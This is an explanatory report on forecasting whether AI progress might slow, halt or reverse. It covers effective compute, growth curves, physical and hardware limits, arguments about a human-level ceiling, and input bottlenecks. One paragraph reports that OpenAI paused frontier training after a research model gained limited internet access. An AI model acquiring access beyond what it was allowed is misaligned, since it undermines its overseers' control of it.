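# What if AI progress stops? Limits, halts and reversals in long-run forecasting

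## What it would mean for AI progress to stop

Most long-run forecasts of what artificial intelligence (AI) will be able to do, and when, depend on a stated assumption, usually that nothing interrupts progress. Only a small literature covers the case where something does. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge gave a talk on it in 2007, and the OECD has a scenario named "Progress Stalls". People use "AI progress stops" to mean several different events, so a forecaster has to specify which one before giving it a probability.

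### Terms

Frontier capability is what the best existing AI systems can do, whether or not their makers have released them. In a slowdown, frontier capability still grows, but clearly more slowly than before. Progress in hard disks slowed this way after about 2010, when manufacturers kept packing more data onto each disk but made far smaller yearly gains than in the 1990s. In a halt, capability stays about level for a stated period, whatever the cause. For example, the best rocket engines that burn hydrogen and oxygen get only slightly more push from a kilogram of propellant than the Space Shuttle's main engines did in 1981.

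A plateau is a level stretch in a particular measurement, which may or may not reflect a halt. The clock speed of computer processors nearly levelled off in the mid-2000s, yet computers kept getting faster at much of their work because engineers put several processors on each chip. A ceiling is a level that nothing can exceed under stated conditions, such as given hardware, methods or physical law. A solar cell with one light-absorbing junction can turn at most about a third of ordinary sunlight into electricity, but that ceiling doesn't apply to cells with several stacked junctions, which do better. A reversal is a fall in the best capability that anyone can use. When British Airways and Air France retired Concorde in 2003, the fastest scheduled flight across the Atlantic became several hours longer.

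In *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, Leicht (2024) notes that AI has had plateaus and regressions before, sometimes called AI winters, and expects any future ones to be temporary.

### What drives capability

Developers make a modern AI model by running a learning algorithm over a large body of data on many chips. They need computing power ("compute"), data, researchers who find better algorithms, and money to pay for it all. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), describes three growth rates that multiply together. For about six decades, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing each year as the year before. Investment in computing hardware has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year over the last decade. Algorithms have also become more efficient, and the computing needed to match a landmark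 image-recognition system from 2012 has since fallen by a factor of about three a year.

Effective compute combines these trends by multiplying computing power by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. On these figures, it grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25 a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to ten. They warn that each factor is uncertain, and cite one estimate of sixfold annual growth for algorithms alone. If investment stopped growing and the other two trends held, effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, which would be a large slowdown in the inputs but far from a halt.

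But nobody knows how much capability a given increase in effective compute produces. If each equal step in capability requires ten times as much effective compute as the last, then tenfold growth a year produces only one step a year. If capability rises in proportion to effective compute, it also grows tenfold a year. Genewein and colleagues leave both possibilities open. The effect of adding researchers is similarly uncertain, since in the economic models that Ord (2026) reviews in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubling their number less than doubles the output, and ideas get harder to find as the easy ones are used up. Frontier capability could therefore level off while every input was still growing.

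### Shapes of growth

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the standard equations, in which A is capability on some numerical scale and k is its initial growth rate. Exponential growth follows dA/dt = kA, so capability grows in proportion to its current level. A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid, follows dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, where K is the ceiling. The subtracted term is negligible while A is small and cancels all growth once A reaches K. One form of faster-than-exponential growth follows dA/dt = kAʳ, with r greater than 1. In the table, every curve starts at 1. The exponential doubles every year, the logistic curve starts at almost the same rate and has a ceiling of 1,000, and the faster-than-exponential curve in the last column has an r of 1.1.

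| Year | Linear (adds 1 a year) | Exponential | Logistic | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 15.8 | 25.7 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 60.2 | 216 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 204 | 3,250 |
| 10 | 11 | 1,024 | 506 | 135,000 |
| 12 | 13 | 4,096 | 804 | 55 million |

In year 4 the exponential and logistic values differ by less than 2 per cent, which is well within the error of most measurements of AI. The S-shaped logistic curve begins to flatten only after its inflection point, at half the ceiling. It reaches that point just before year 10, when capability has grown about 500-fold. A good exponential fit to past data is therefore very weak evidence of whether a ceiling lies ahead.

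The last column would reach infinity in the fifteenth year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this, and treats these models as accurate for at most part of the path. The usual reason for considering them is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces better AI systems. Ord shows that growth in discrete rounds can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time, which is the time one round takes, shrinks towards zero fast enough. He thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring it arbitrarily close to zero.

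All of these shapes depend on the scale. Ord notes that chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo rating but exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, though both measures describe the same games. Lewis (2026) argues more generally in *General capability* that scores can rank AI models without showing how much better one is than another. This matters more for a slowdown than for a halt, because growth can be slowing on one scale and not on another, while a ranking is enough to tell whether a better system has appeared.

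### Bounded, near the bound, reversible

Arguments about limits often conflate three claims: that progress has a bound, that the bound is near, and that progress can reverse. People can easily treat evidence for one as if it supported the others.

The speed of light limits how fast any spacecraft can travel, but the fastest probe yet launched has reached less than a thousandth of it, so this limit will not affect the rockets of the next decade. In the board game checkers, programs have already reached the limit. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his colleagues proved that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw, and their program cannot lose. Nobody has lost that ability since, so reaching a limit does not in itself cause a reversal. A reversal can also happen without a limit being reached. Concorde's owners withdrew it even though physics and engineering still allowed it to fly. A nearby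 limit may also apply to less than people suppose. Single-junction solar cells, for example, are close to their maximum efficiency, but solar cells in general still have room to improve.

Two publications from November 2026 call for the same care. Constantin (2026), in the news article *Stanford AI100 report*, relayed a long-running Stanford study's finding that scaling is hitting limits. Ten days later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that the capabilities that matter for AI research were rising fast and getting harder to measure. Both can be right. Scaling, the practice of enlarging models and their training runs, is one method among several, and a limit on it is a ceiling under stated conditions. Ord lists a series of possible ceilings, from the limits of a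 particular kind of algorithm to the limits of intelligence itself, and thinks that progress might stop far below the highest.

### The frontier and everyday use

If progress stopped at the frontier, existing AI systems would continue to spread and get cheaper. Genewein and colleagues consider a scenario in which investment also stops growing. Better hardware and more efficient algorithms would still cut the cost of running a given AI task by at least a factor of four a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 after six years and just under $1,000 after ten. The paper calls the result Cognitive Industrialization, in which mental work that today's AI can do becomes a standard commodity.

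That projection depends on what caused the halt. If researchers had run out of ways to build better models, costs might well keep falling. A war that destroyed chip factories would stop both progress at the frontier and the fall in prices. Genewein and colleagues add that cheap old models might not be enough in contests such as cyber-defence, where each side needs the best model available.

Leicht points out that computing power gets cheaper during a halt, which produces a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that allows fast progress when work resumes. He concludes that if today's language models had arrived when computing was a hundred times more cost-efficient, their capabilities would have grown much faster, leaving less time to legislate.

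Falling prices and rising user numbers are weak evidence that the frontier is still moving, and a pause at one company is equally weak evidence that it has stopped. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, and resumed on 1 October. By late November, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter (*AI #196*), OpenAI had released new models and Google had released Gemini Neon.

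### Bostrom's four families

A permanent halt in AI progress would matter for humanity's future as well as for AI. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) sorts long-run futures into four groups. In extinction, humanity dies out. In recurrent collapse, civilisation repeatedly falls and rebuilds. In a plateau, technology levels off before it fundamentally alters the human condition. In posthumanity, technological or economic development radically changes that condition, for example in population size or length of life. Bostrom uses "plateau" for a state of the world, while the rest of this report uses it more narrowly for a level stretch in a measurement.

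Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse needs a finely tuned cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak to kill everyone. He is also sceptical of a permanent plateau, and considers whether impossibility, difficulty or choice could cause one. He sets impossibility aside because physical law seems to permit a posthuman condition. Difficulty could cause a plateau only if the work could not be split into feasible steps and every route was blocked, including biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI. For choice to cause one, people would have to lose the will to continue, enforce that decision in every country and keep it up for tens of thousands of years, without tools such as mind control that would themselves transform the human condition. He grants that a very stable political system with strong powers of surveillance might maintain a plateau for a long time.

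This rests on Bostrom's Technological Completion Conjecture, which is that if research does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He says it could be false, because a technology might be possible and yet stay out of reach however long people tried.

A lasting halt in AI would most naturally count as a plateau, but only if the other routes to posthumanity are blocked too. If AI levelled off at a far superhuman level, that would count as posthumanity. If a war wiped out advanced computing and people later rebuilt it, the episode might be one cycle of recurrent collapse. A twenty-year halt could occur in any of these families of scenarios. Bostrom's case against a plateau relies on immense stretches of time, in which even slow research eventually succeeds, so it helps little in judging whether progress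 will stop in the 2030s.

### A question that can be settled

To make "AI progress stops" a question that can be resolved, a forecaster has to specify a measure of progress, a threshold, a duration, a date and a rule for handling unreleased models.

Whether AI progress has stopped often depends on how it is measured. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, counted in the time a skilled human would need. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons from benchmark tests greatly overstate what AI does in real research work. He finds that, at an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. Zvi, in *AI #197*, reports that OpenAI has proposed another measure, perplexity, which scores how well a model predicts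 text. In the same issue, he judges OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, to be more intelligent but in many ways less useful, so whether it counts as an advance or a step back depends on which of the two is measured.

The threshold defines "about level", and the duration keeps an ordinary gap between two releases from counting as a halt. The date matters because risk accumulates. A hazard rate is the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. At a constant hazard rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of at least one halt is 40 per cent over ten years and 64 per cent over twenty, so two forecasters who agree on the rate can give very different probabilities if their end dates differ. Frontier capability includes unreleased models by definition, but outsiders can seldom check them. Kinniment and colleagues tested public models. A question limited to public models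 is easier to settle, but companies merely withholding their best systems would count as a halt.

One workable forecasting question would be "Will there be three consecutive years, beginning before 2036, in which the longest 50 per cent time horizon of any AI system rises by less than a quarter?" The question would also need a specified set of tasks, a judge, and a rule for what happens if systems come to pass every task. Without that rule, a test that had become too easy would look like a halt in progress. Unreleased systems would have to count if an independent evaluator had tested them.

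Small changes in how a question defines a stop can reverse the answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own estimates of how often its AI agents complete research tasks unaided. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks that take four to eight hours. Suppose one forecaster says progress has stopped if agents fail to reach 50 per cent in either class by October, and another says it has stopped if neither rate rises by ten percentage points. Progress stopped by the first definition but not by the second. Someone who in March expected exactly these figures should have put the probability of a stop near 100 per cent under the first definition and near zero under the second.

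## Estimating the upper limit on machine intelligence

Machine intelligence almost certainly has an upper limit, since any computer has a finite supply of matter and energy. The limit matters to a forecast only if AI could approach it within the forecast period. Ord lists six kinds of ceiling that might stop an AI that improves itself, and the list applies equally well to progress driven by people. They are, from most distant to nearest, the limits of intelligence itself, of intelligence per unit of resource, of the type of hardware, of the type of algorithm and of the training data, and then an earlier stall caused by the AI's initial weaknesses. Progress stops at the lowest ceiling, so a forecaster has to estimate the distance to each. Physicists and engineers have worked out some of these distances for hardware, but nobody has done the same for algorithms or data.

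### The limits of intelligence itself

The best-developed theory of a perfect reasoner is AIXI, a mathematical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised. Genewein and colleagues, who include Hutter, explain how it works. The agent acts in an unknown environment and receives an observation and a reward after each action. It starts with a hypothesis for every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. After each observation it adjusts the weights by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities on new evidence. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across all the hypotheses.

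Shane Legg and Hutter built a measure of intelligence on the same idea:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates the environment. The sum runs over all computable environments. Suppose there were only three, with programs of 2, 3 and 3 bits, giving them weights of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. A specialist that earned a reward of 1 in one of the 3-bit environments and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125. A generalist that earned 0.6 in all three would score 0.3. AIXI has the highest possible score, although a specialist can beat it at a particular task.

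No computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider every possible program, including those that never finish running, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of those. Programmers can approximate AIXI, and more computing power improves the approximation. But brute-force versions need enormous increases in computing power for small gains, because each extra bit of program length doubles the number of programs to test. Considering programs 20 bits longer takes about a million times as much work.

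AIXI therefore shows that intelligence, on this measure, has a maximum. Nobody can compute the score, so this result doesn't show how far below the maximum people or current AI systems are. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that performance averaged over all computable worlds may be a poor guide to usefulness in the actual world.

Hutter's *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) asks whether intelligence is bounded and distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence. A computer that runs the same program a thousand times faster gives the same answers, with the same blind spots, a thousand times sooner. Genewein and colleagues describe Hutter's picture of digital minds that live in a virtual world and keep acquiring computing power. As their world sped up, these minds might notice only that the outside world was slowing down. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018)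 cites Hutter for the more basic difficulty that it is unclear how to measure intelligence. A forecast of a ceiling should therefore state whether it concerns speed, a score or performance at particular tasks.

Even a perfect reasoner would fail at many things. The best possible chess player cannot win with only a king left. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until the forecast is useless. If the error doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise would extend a useful forecast by only about twenty days.

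Other problems have answers that take too long to find. One example is picking, from a list of numbers, a set that adds up to a given total. A computer that checked 10²⁴ sets a second would need about 15 days to try every set from a list of 100 numbers, and 5 × 10²⁸ years for a list of 200. Cleverer methods can handle longer lists, but on the hardest cases every known method becomes too slow once the list is long enough. Genewein and colleagues point out that such limits often apply only to the worst cases, and that approximate answers can be good enough in practice.

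A reasoner also needs facts that only experiments can supply, and many experiments cannot be sped up. Suppose a medical research programme takes ten years, and researchers spend four of them waiting to see how patients respond. Infinitely fast thinking would cut the programme to four years, making it only 2.5 times as fast. Researchers can sometimes simulate an experiment instead, but organisms, economies and societies may be too complex to simulate accurately enough.

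These limits rule out an all-knowing or all-powerful machine, but they don't settle most practical questions. Genewein and colleagues caution that it is hard to deduce from the limits whether a superintelligence could cure ageing or simulate a human brain.

### What physics allows

The energy in a computer limits how many operations it can perform each second. Lloyd's *Ultimate physical limits to computation* calculates this limit for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a clearly different state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant, so it can perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. By E = mc², a kilogram of matter contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives a limit of 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the work among many processors does not raise the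 total, because each processor has less energy and runs more slowly.

Ordinary laptops are far slower than Lloyd's limit because nearly all their energy is locked up in the mass of their particles, and because they use billions of electrons to store one bit. The limit implies that Moore's law, taken as a doubling of computing power every 18 months, cannot last beyond about 2250. Lloyd says there is no guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limit.

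Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation*, derive a looser limit from the accelerating expansion of the universe. Distant matter is moving out of reach, so a civilisation can collect only a finite amount of energy, about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. They calculate that this is enough to process 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits in total, and conclude that Moore's law can last no more than 600 years. A rough check supports this. At one doubling every 18 months, 600 years allows 400 doublings, which multiply the starting value by about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰.

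Heat sets a much nearer limit. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A one-gigawatt data centre uses a billion joules a second, so at that temperature it could erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁹ bits a second.

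AI engineers usually count floating-point operations, which are additions or multiplications of numbers in a format that computers use for fractions. An ordinary circuit erases many bits during each operation, and the number depends on its design. The comparison with real chips therefore requires an assumption about how many bits are erased per operation, and the table below shows the result for 1 bit and for 100.

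In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate that CMOS, the technology in almost all current processors, can perform at most 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit floating-point operations per joule. That is about 200 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. They aimed for accuracy to within a factor of ten. The last column of the table assumes that energy efficiency rises 1.5-fold a year, the historical rate for computing per dollar.

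| One-gigawatt data centre | Operations a second | Multiple of 2023 chips | Years from 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips of 2023 | 2.4 × 10²² | 1 | 0 |
| Best possible CMOS chips | 4.7 × 10²⁴ | 200 | 13 |
| Landauer's limit, 100 bits erased per operation | 3.5 × 10²⁷ | 150,000 | 29 |
| Landauer's limit, 1 bit erased per operation | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 15 million | 41 |

On these assumptions, CMOS chips would reach their limit in about 2036, well within the span of a long-run forecast. Chips have improved since 2023, so the remaining margin is now less than 200-fold. But the limit applies only to CMOS chips, and only to computing per unit of energy. Engineers could switch to another technology, or developers could pay for more power.

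Landauer's limit also has an exception, because it applies only to operations that destroy information. A NOT operation, which turns a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0, destroys none, because anyone can recover the input from the output. Lloyd notes that such reversible operations need not give off heat in principle, and that Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that they are enough for any computation. Nobody has built a large, practical computer this way, so the exception matters more for the distant future than for a forecast to 2040.

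If chips stopped improving but investment and algorithmic progress continued at the rates in the previous section, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 a year, instead of 11.25. Reaching the hardware ceiling would therefore slow this growth, but wouldn't stop it unless something else also failed, such as the supply of chips, power or data.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) models how a facility's power, cooling and bandwidth limit the speed at which AI capability can rise, rather than the level it can finally reach. Such a limit can rule out runaway growth but still allow capability to keep rising for a long time.

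Even if AI made the best possible use of its energy and matter, it could still grow by acquiring more. The Sun gives off enough power to run about 400 million billion one-gigawatt data centres. Ord observes that the Sun is only one of some 200 billion stars in the galaxy, but that expansion to the others would be slow. A galaxy-wide intelligence might be more capable than one with a single star.

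### Algorithms, data and early stalls

Far less is known about the limits that AI might reach first. Ord suggests that even the best possible neural network, the type of program behind nearly all current AI, may fall far short of what a different method could do with the same computing power. Nobody has derived a limit for neural networks comparable to Landauer's limit for heat.

Genewein and colleagues offer theoretical arguments, which they describe as neither complete nor conclusive, that this ceiling is high. On some accounts, training a large model to predict text, as developers now do first, roughly approximates the prediction that AIXI performs. Planning and search could supply much of the rest of what AIXI does. If so, the present approach could go well beyond human level without meeting a fundamental obstacle. However, current models still have trouble learning continually, handling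 very long tasks and planning reliably.

More computing power alone is not enough to reach a high ceiling. Searching blindly through all the possibilities fails in almost every realistic problem, and even chess programs depend on ways to ignore most possible moves. Progress within the present approach therefore needs a continuing supply of ideas, which could run out before anyone reaches the best possible neural network.

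Training data could limit some skills and not others. Ord points out that the available data contains little of the knowledge that people cannot put into words, or of the context in which they act. He also notes that much recent progress came from training models on tasks whose answers a program can check. This method suits proofs and software, but not advice on whether to close a factory, because the result may take years to appear and nobody can see what would have happened otherwise. In fields where results are this hard to check, performance might level off even with unlimited computing power. A forecaster could miss such a halt by measuring progress only in mathematics and programming, or miss rapid progress elsewhere by measuring only business judgement.

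The nearest ceiling on the list is a stall caused by the AI itself. Ord suggests that an AI might lack something it needs to keep improving, or that its growing size and complexity might eventually cancel out the gains. For example, a program might become so complicated that each repair introduces as many faults as it removes. Better programs would be possible, but nobody could reach them by modifying this one. Different starting points could then lead to different final levels, and nobody could predict those levels from physics.

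### A ceiling at human level

Google DeepMind plans its safety work on the assumption that AI will keep improving at a task after it matches the most capable person. It calls this assumption "no human ceiling". People often assume instead that AI will level off at about the ability of the best human experts.

DeepMind gives three reasons for assuming that AI will not stop at the level of the best people. First, AI has already surpassed people at several tasks, including playing chess, Go and shogi and predicting the shapes of proteins. Second, AI systems have become more general. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess, while a single modern model can translate, write software and answer scientific questions. Third, DeepMind looked for a principled argument that AI should stop at that level and did not find one. It admits that this last reason is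 partly anecdotal, since such an argument might exist without its researchers knowing.

Chess ratings show how wide the gap can be. The best program had an Elo rating of 3643 in 2024, while the highest rating any person has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in 2014. A player with a lead of d points has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, so the program's 761-point lead gives it an expected score of 0.988. A draw counts as half a win, so the program might win fewer than 98.8 per cent of the games. The comparison is approximate because programs and people earn their ratings in separate pools of players.

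Biology gives a further reason to doubt a ceiling at human level. A human brain has to fit inside a skull and runs on about 20 watts, and there is no reason to think a machine should have the same limits. A one-gigawatt data centre uses as much power as 50 million brains. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* covers the computer scientist Toby Walsh's objections to an intelligence explosion. Walsh criticised the common belief that human level is a critical threshold beyond which progress takes off, and his criticism applies equally to the belief that progress stops there.

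But success at games is weak evidence about most other work. A game has fixed rules and a definite result, and a program can easily play millions of games against itself. The first version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly from human games. Later versions learned only by playing themselves and became stronger, so human examples did not limit performance in Go. This was possible because the rules determine who wins. A manager or a diplomat rarely gets such clear feedback, and cannot repeat the same situation millions of times.

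One possible argument for a human ceiling is that a model that learns only by imitating what people write might never do much better than people. The argument fails for AI that also learns from practice, as long as it can check the results. Genewein and colleagues list several recent achievements that nobody could have copied from a textbook, including hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Mathematics is much broader than chess, but it also has a reliable test of success. The evidence against a human ceiling is therefore strong for work that a machine can check, and much weaker for other work.

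Even if no single AI could exceed human intelligence, a group of them might. Genewein and colleagues think it unlikely that AI will level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AIs are counted. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, run the copies at higher speed, and let them share what they learn. If AIs matched good human researchers but never surpassed them, 10,000 copies working ten times as fast would still do 100,000 researcher-years of work every year. Much of that work might be duplicated, but the total could go well beyond what any human team has done.

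### The case that general machine intelligence is impossible

Some philosophers and scientists argue that AI will never reach general human intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith defend this view in their essay *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026). They hold that human intelligence comes from a complex system, meaning one that keeps evolving, depends on its context and never settles into a stable set of possible states. They argue that mathematics can only partly describe such systems. Computers can only run mathematical models, so without an adequate model of human intelligence, no amount of computing power will reproduce it.

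The core of their case is non-ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the long-run average for one instance equals the average across many instances. They borrow an example from economics in which the two averages differ. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so over 100 rounds the average wealth of a large group of gamblers should grow about 130-fold. But a typical gambler wins half the rounds and loses half, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 100 rounds, a typical gambler who started with £100 has about 50p.

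Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic in a very complicated way. A machine-learning system is trained to do well on past data, and the usual guarantees that it will do well on new data assume that both come from the same source. In an open and changing world they often don't, so good results in training don't guarantee good results in the future.

One theoretical objection that Landgrebe and Smith address relies on a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. If intelligent behaviour is such a function, then some network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the theorem doesn't show that training would ever find that network, and that it assumes a fixed function, whereas human behaviour keeps changing. They are right about what the theorem proves, but their reply rebuts only one argument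 for general machine intelligence.

The other objection is that a brain is a physical system, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith call the second claim a conjecture, and point out that a simulation would need the initial state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, as well as the brain's surroundings. But they agree that the mind is material, and they do not claim that a complex system would be uncomputable if people knew its dynamics. The impossibility they argue for therefore depends on what people can find out and build, not on a law of physics.

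An engineer could also object that nobody needs a complete model of a brain to match what it does, just as aircraft designers didn't need a complete model of a bird. People learn from limited experience in the same changing world. Landgrebe and Smith say that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation, and call this ability intelligence. If brains can do this by purely physical means, the lack of a mathematical guarantee doesn't show that a machine can't. To make their case, they need another difference between brains and all possible learning machines. They suggest practical intelligence, which operates below consciousness and for which they think no training data could exist. Experiments could test whether machines can acquire such skills through practice.

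The theory of AIXI also bears on Landgrebe and Smith's argument. Genewein and colleagues state that AIXI acts optimally on average even in environments that keep changing and contain living creatures, as long as a computer could simulate those environments. So change alone does not rule out general intelligence in principle. But nobody can build AIXI, so it cannot be the machine that proves Landgrebe and Smith wrong.

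Landgrebe and Smith also question the evidence from tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems from a well-known programming test and found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of them. Landgrebe and Smith accept that flawed tests don't show that general machine intelligence is impossible, and that models are still improving on tests designed to prevent cheating. They predict that AI will fail on constantly renewed tests that use material absent from its training. The new mathematical proofs count against a broad version of this prediction, but we can learn little from them about open-ended work where nobody can check the answer.

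AI progress could continue even if the thesis is right. Landgrebe and Smith consider language models useful partial models, and very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. A machine could fall short of general human intelligence forever and still get better each year at writing software, designing drugs or breaking into computers. A 10 per cent chance that the thesis is true therefore doesn't by itself add 10 percentage points to the chance of a halt before 2036.

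### Inferring a near ceiling from a distant one

Machine intelligence can have an upper limit without being near it. Forecasters who miss this distinction often argue that "no exponential lasts for ever, so AI will soon level off". It was just as true in 2012 that no exponential lasts for ever, and a decade of rapid progress followed, so forecasters cannot use that fact to predict when progress will stop.

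Suppose a forecaster expects AI to level off by 2035 because of Landauer's limit. Even if each operation erases 100 bits, that limit is 150,000 times the efficiency of 2023 chips. Efficiency would have to rise about 2.7-fold every year to reach it in twelve years, but the rate assumed in the table above is 1.5-fold. At that rate, chips would be only about 130 times as efficient by 2035, which is close to the limit for CMOS but still more than a thousand times below Landauer's. AI may still level off by 2035, but Landauer's limit would not be the reason.

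Being far from the physical limits does not prove that progress will continue. Ord warns that discussions of self-improving AI sometimes assume it would stop improving only at the limits of intelligence itself, and then treat the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. We can't infer from the physical room left for better chips where the nearer limits on algorithms and data lie, or whether progress will stall early.

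Both errors are easy to spot in a written forecast, because the forecaster names a limit without estimating how far away it is, how fast AI is approaching it, or what would happen if developers changed their methods. For hardware, a forecaster can roughly estimate the distance and the rate. For algorithms, data and early stalls, the distance is unknown, so an honest forecaster gives a range of probabilities based on other evidence, such as recent measurements of AI and the history of other technologies.

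## Estimating when the inputs to progress run short

People can count chips, power stations and dollars, though nobody can measure how far algorithms are from their limits. Forecasters can estimate when a shortage of these inputs would slow progress by comparing how fast AI developers' needs grow with how fast suppliers can meet them. An input "binds" when it runs short before the others and so sets the pace of progress.

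### What remains when one input stops growing

Genewein and colleagues use annual growth factors of 1.5 for computing per dollar, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. Together, these give a tenfold gain in effective compute in 11 or 12 months. If annual investment stayed level, the same gain would take about 18 months.

The slowdown would also arrive late, because companies keep using the chips they have already bought. Suppose spending on AI chips has been growing 2.5-fold a year and computing power per dollar 1.5-fold, so the total computing power of the world's AI chips has been growing 3.75-fold a year. If spending then levels off, the total would still double in the first year and grow 1.8-fold in the second, before settling towards 1.5-fold growth a year, ignoring chips that wear out.

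The 18-month figure assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, but researchers need computing power to test new ones. Epoch AI, which tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Power demands of frontier AI training* that experiments use about a third of AI's electrical power. Genewein and colleagues attribute most gains in efficiency to many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs, and researchers have to test each one. They can run many of these tests on small models, so algorithmic progress probably depends only partly on computing power. It is unclear how much, because computing power and algorithms improved together throughout the past decade.

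The table shows that computing power now doubles 1.9 times a year and would double only 0.6 times a year with level investment. If algorithmic progress depended entirely on growth in computing power, its doublings per year would fall in the same proportion, reducing annual progress from a factor of 3 to a factor of 1.4.

| Assumption | Growth in computing power | Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Time for a tenfold gain |
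|---|---|---|---|---|
| All trends continue | 3.75 | 3 | 11.25 | 11 months |
| Level investment, independent algorithms | 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 | 18 months |
| Level investment, half-dependent algorithms | 1.5 | 2.05 | 3.1 | 25 months |
| Level investment, fully dependent algorithms | 1.5 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 37 months |
| Level computing power, independent algorithms | 1 | 3 | 3 | 25 months |
| Level computing power, fully dependent algorithms | 1 | 1 | 1 | Never |

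Only the bottom row shows a halt, and it requires an extreme assumption. With a fixed stock of chips, researchers could still run as many experiments each year as before. Algorithmic progress would fade out only if good ideas became so hard to find that the same number of experiments gave ever smaller gains. AI systems that do research could change this relationship between experiments and gains.

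### Growth in 2026

The supply of computing power has recently grown more slowly than these factors imply. Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. Better chips and higher spending both contribute to that figure, so it should be compared with 3.75. If algorithms still improve threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, and a tenfold gain would take 14 months. Epoch sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

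Frontier developers can increase their computing faster than the world's total AI computing grows for a time, by taking a larger share of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing in 2025. If they started with a quarter and grew fourfold a year while the world total grew 2.5-fold, they would need all of it in about three years, and after that they could grow no faster than the total.

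### Epoch's 2024 forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch examined four possible constraints on the size of training runs: power, chip manufacturing, data and latency (the delay as chips exchange results). *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ floating-point operations would probably be possible by 2030. That would be as large a step beyond the models of 2024 as GPT-4 was beyond GPT-2. Epoch expected power to limit training runs first, followed by chip manufacturing.

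The largest known training run produced xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, so the 2030 figure of 2 × 10²⁹ is 400 times larger. Frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the 2030 figure in spring 2029.

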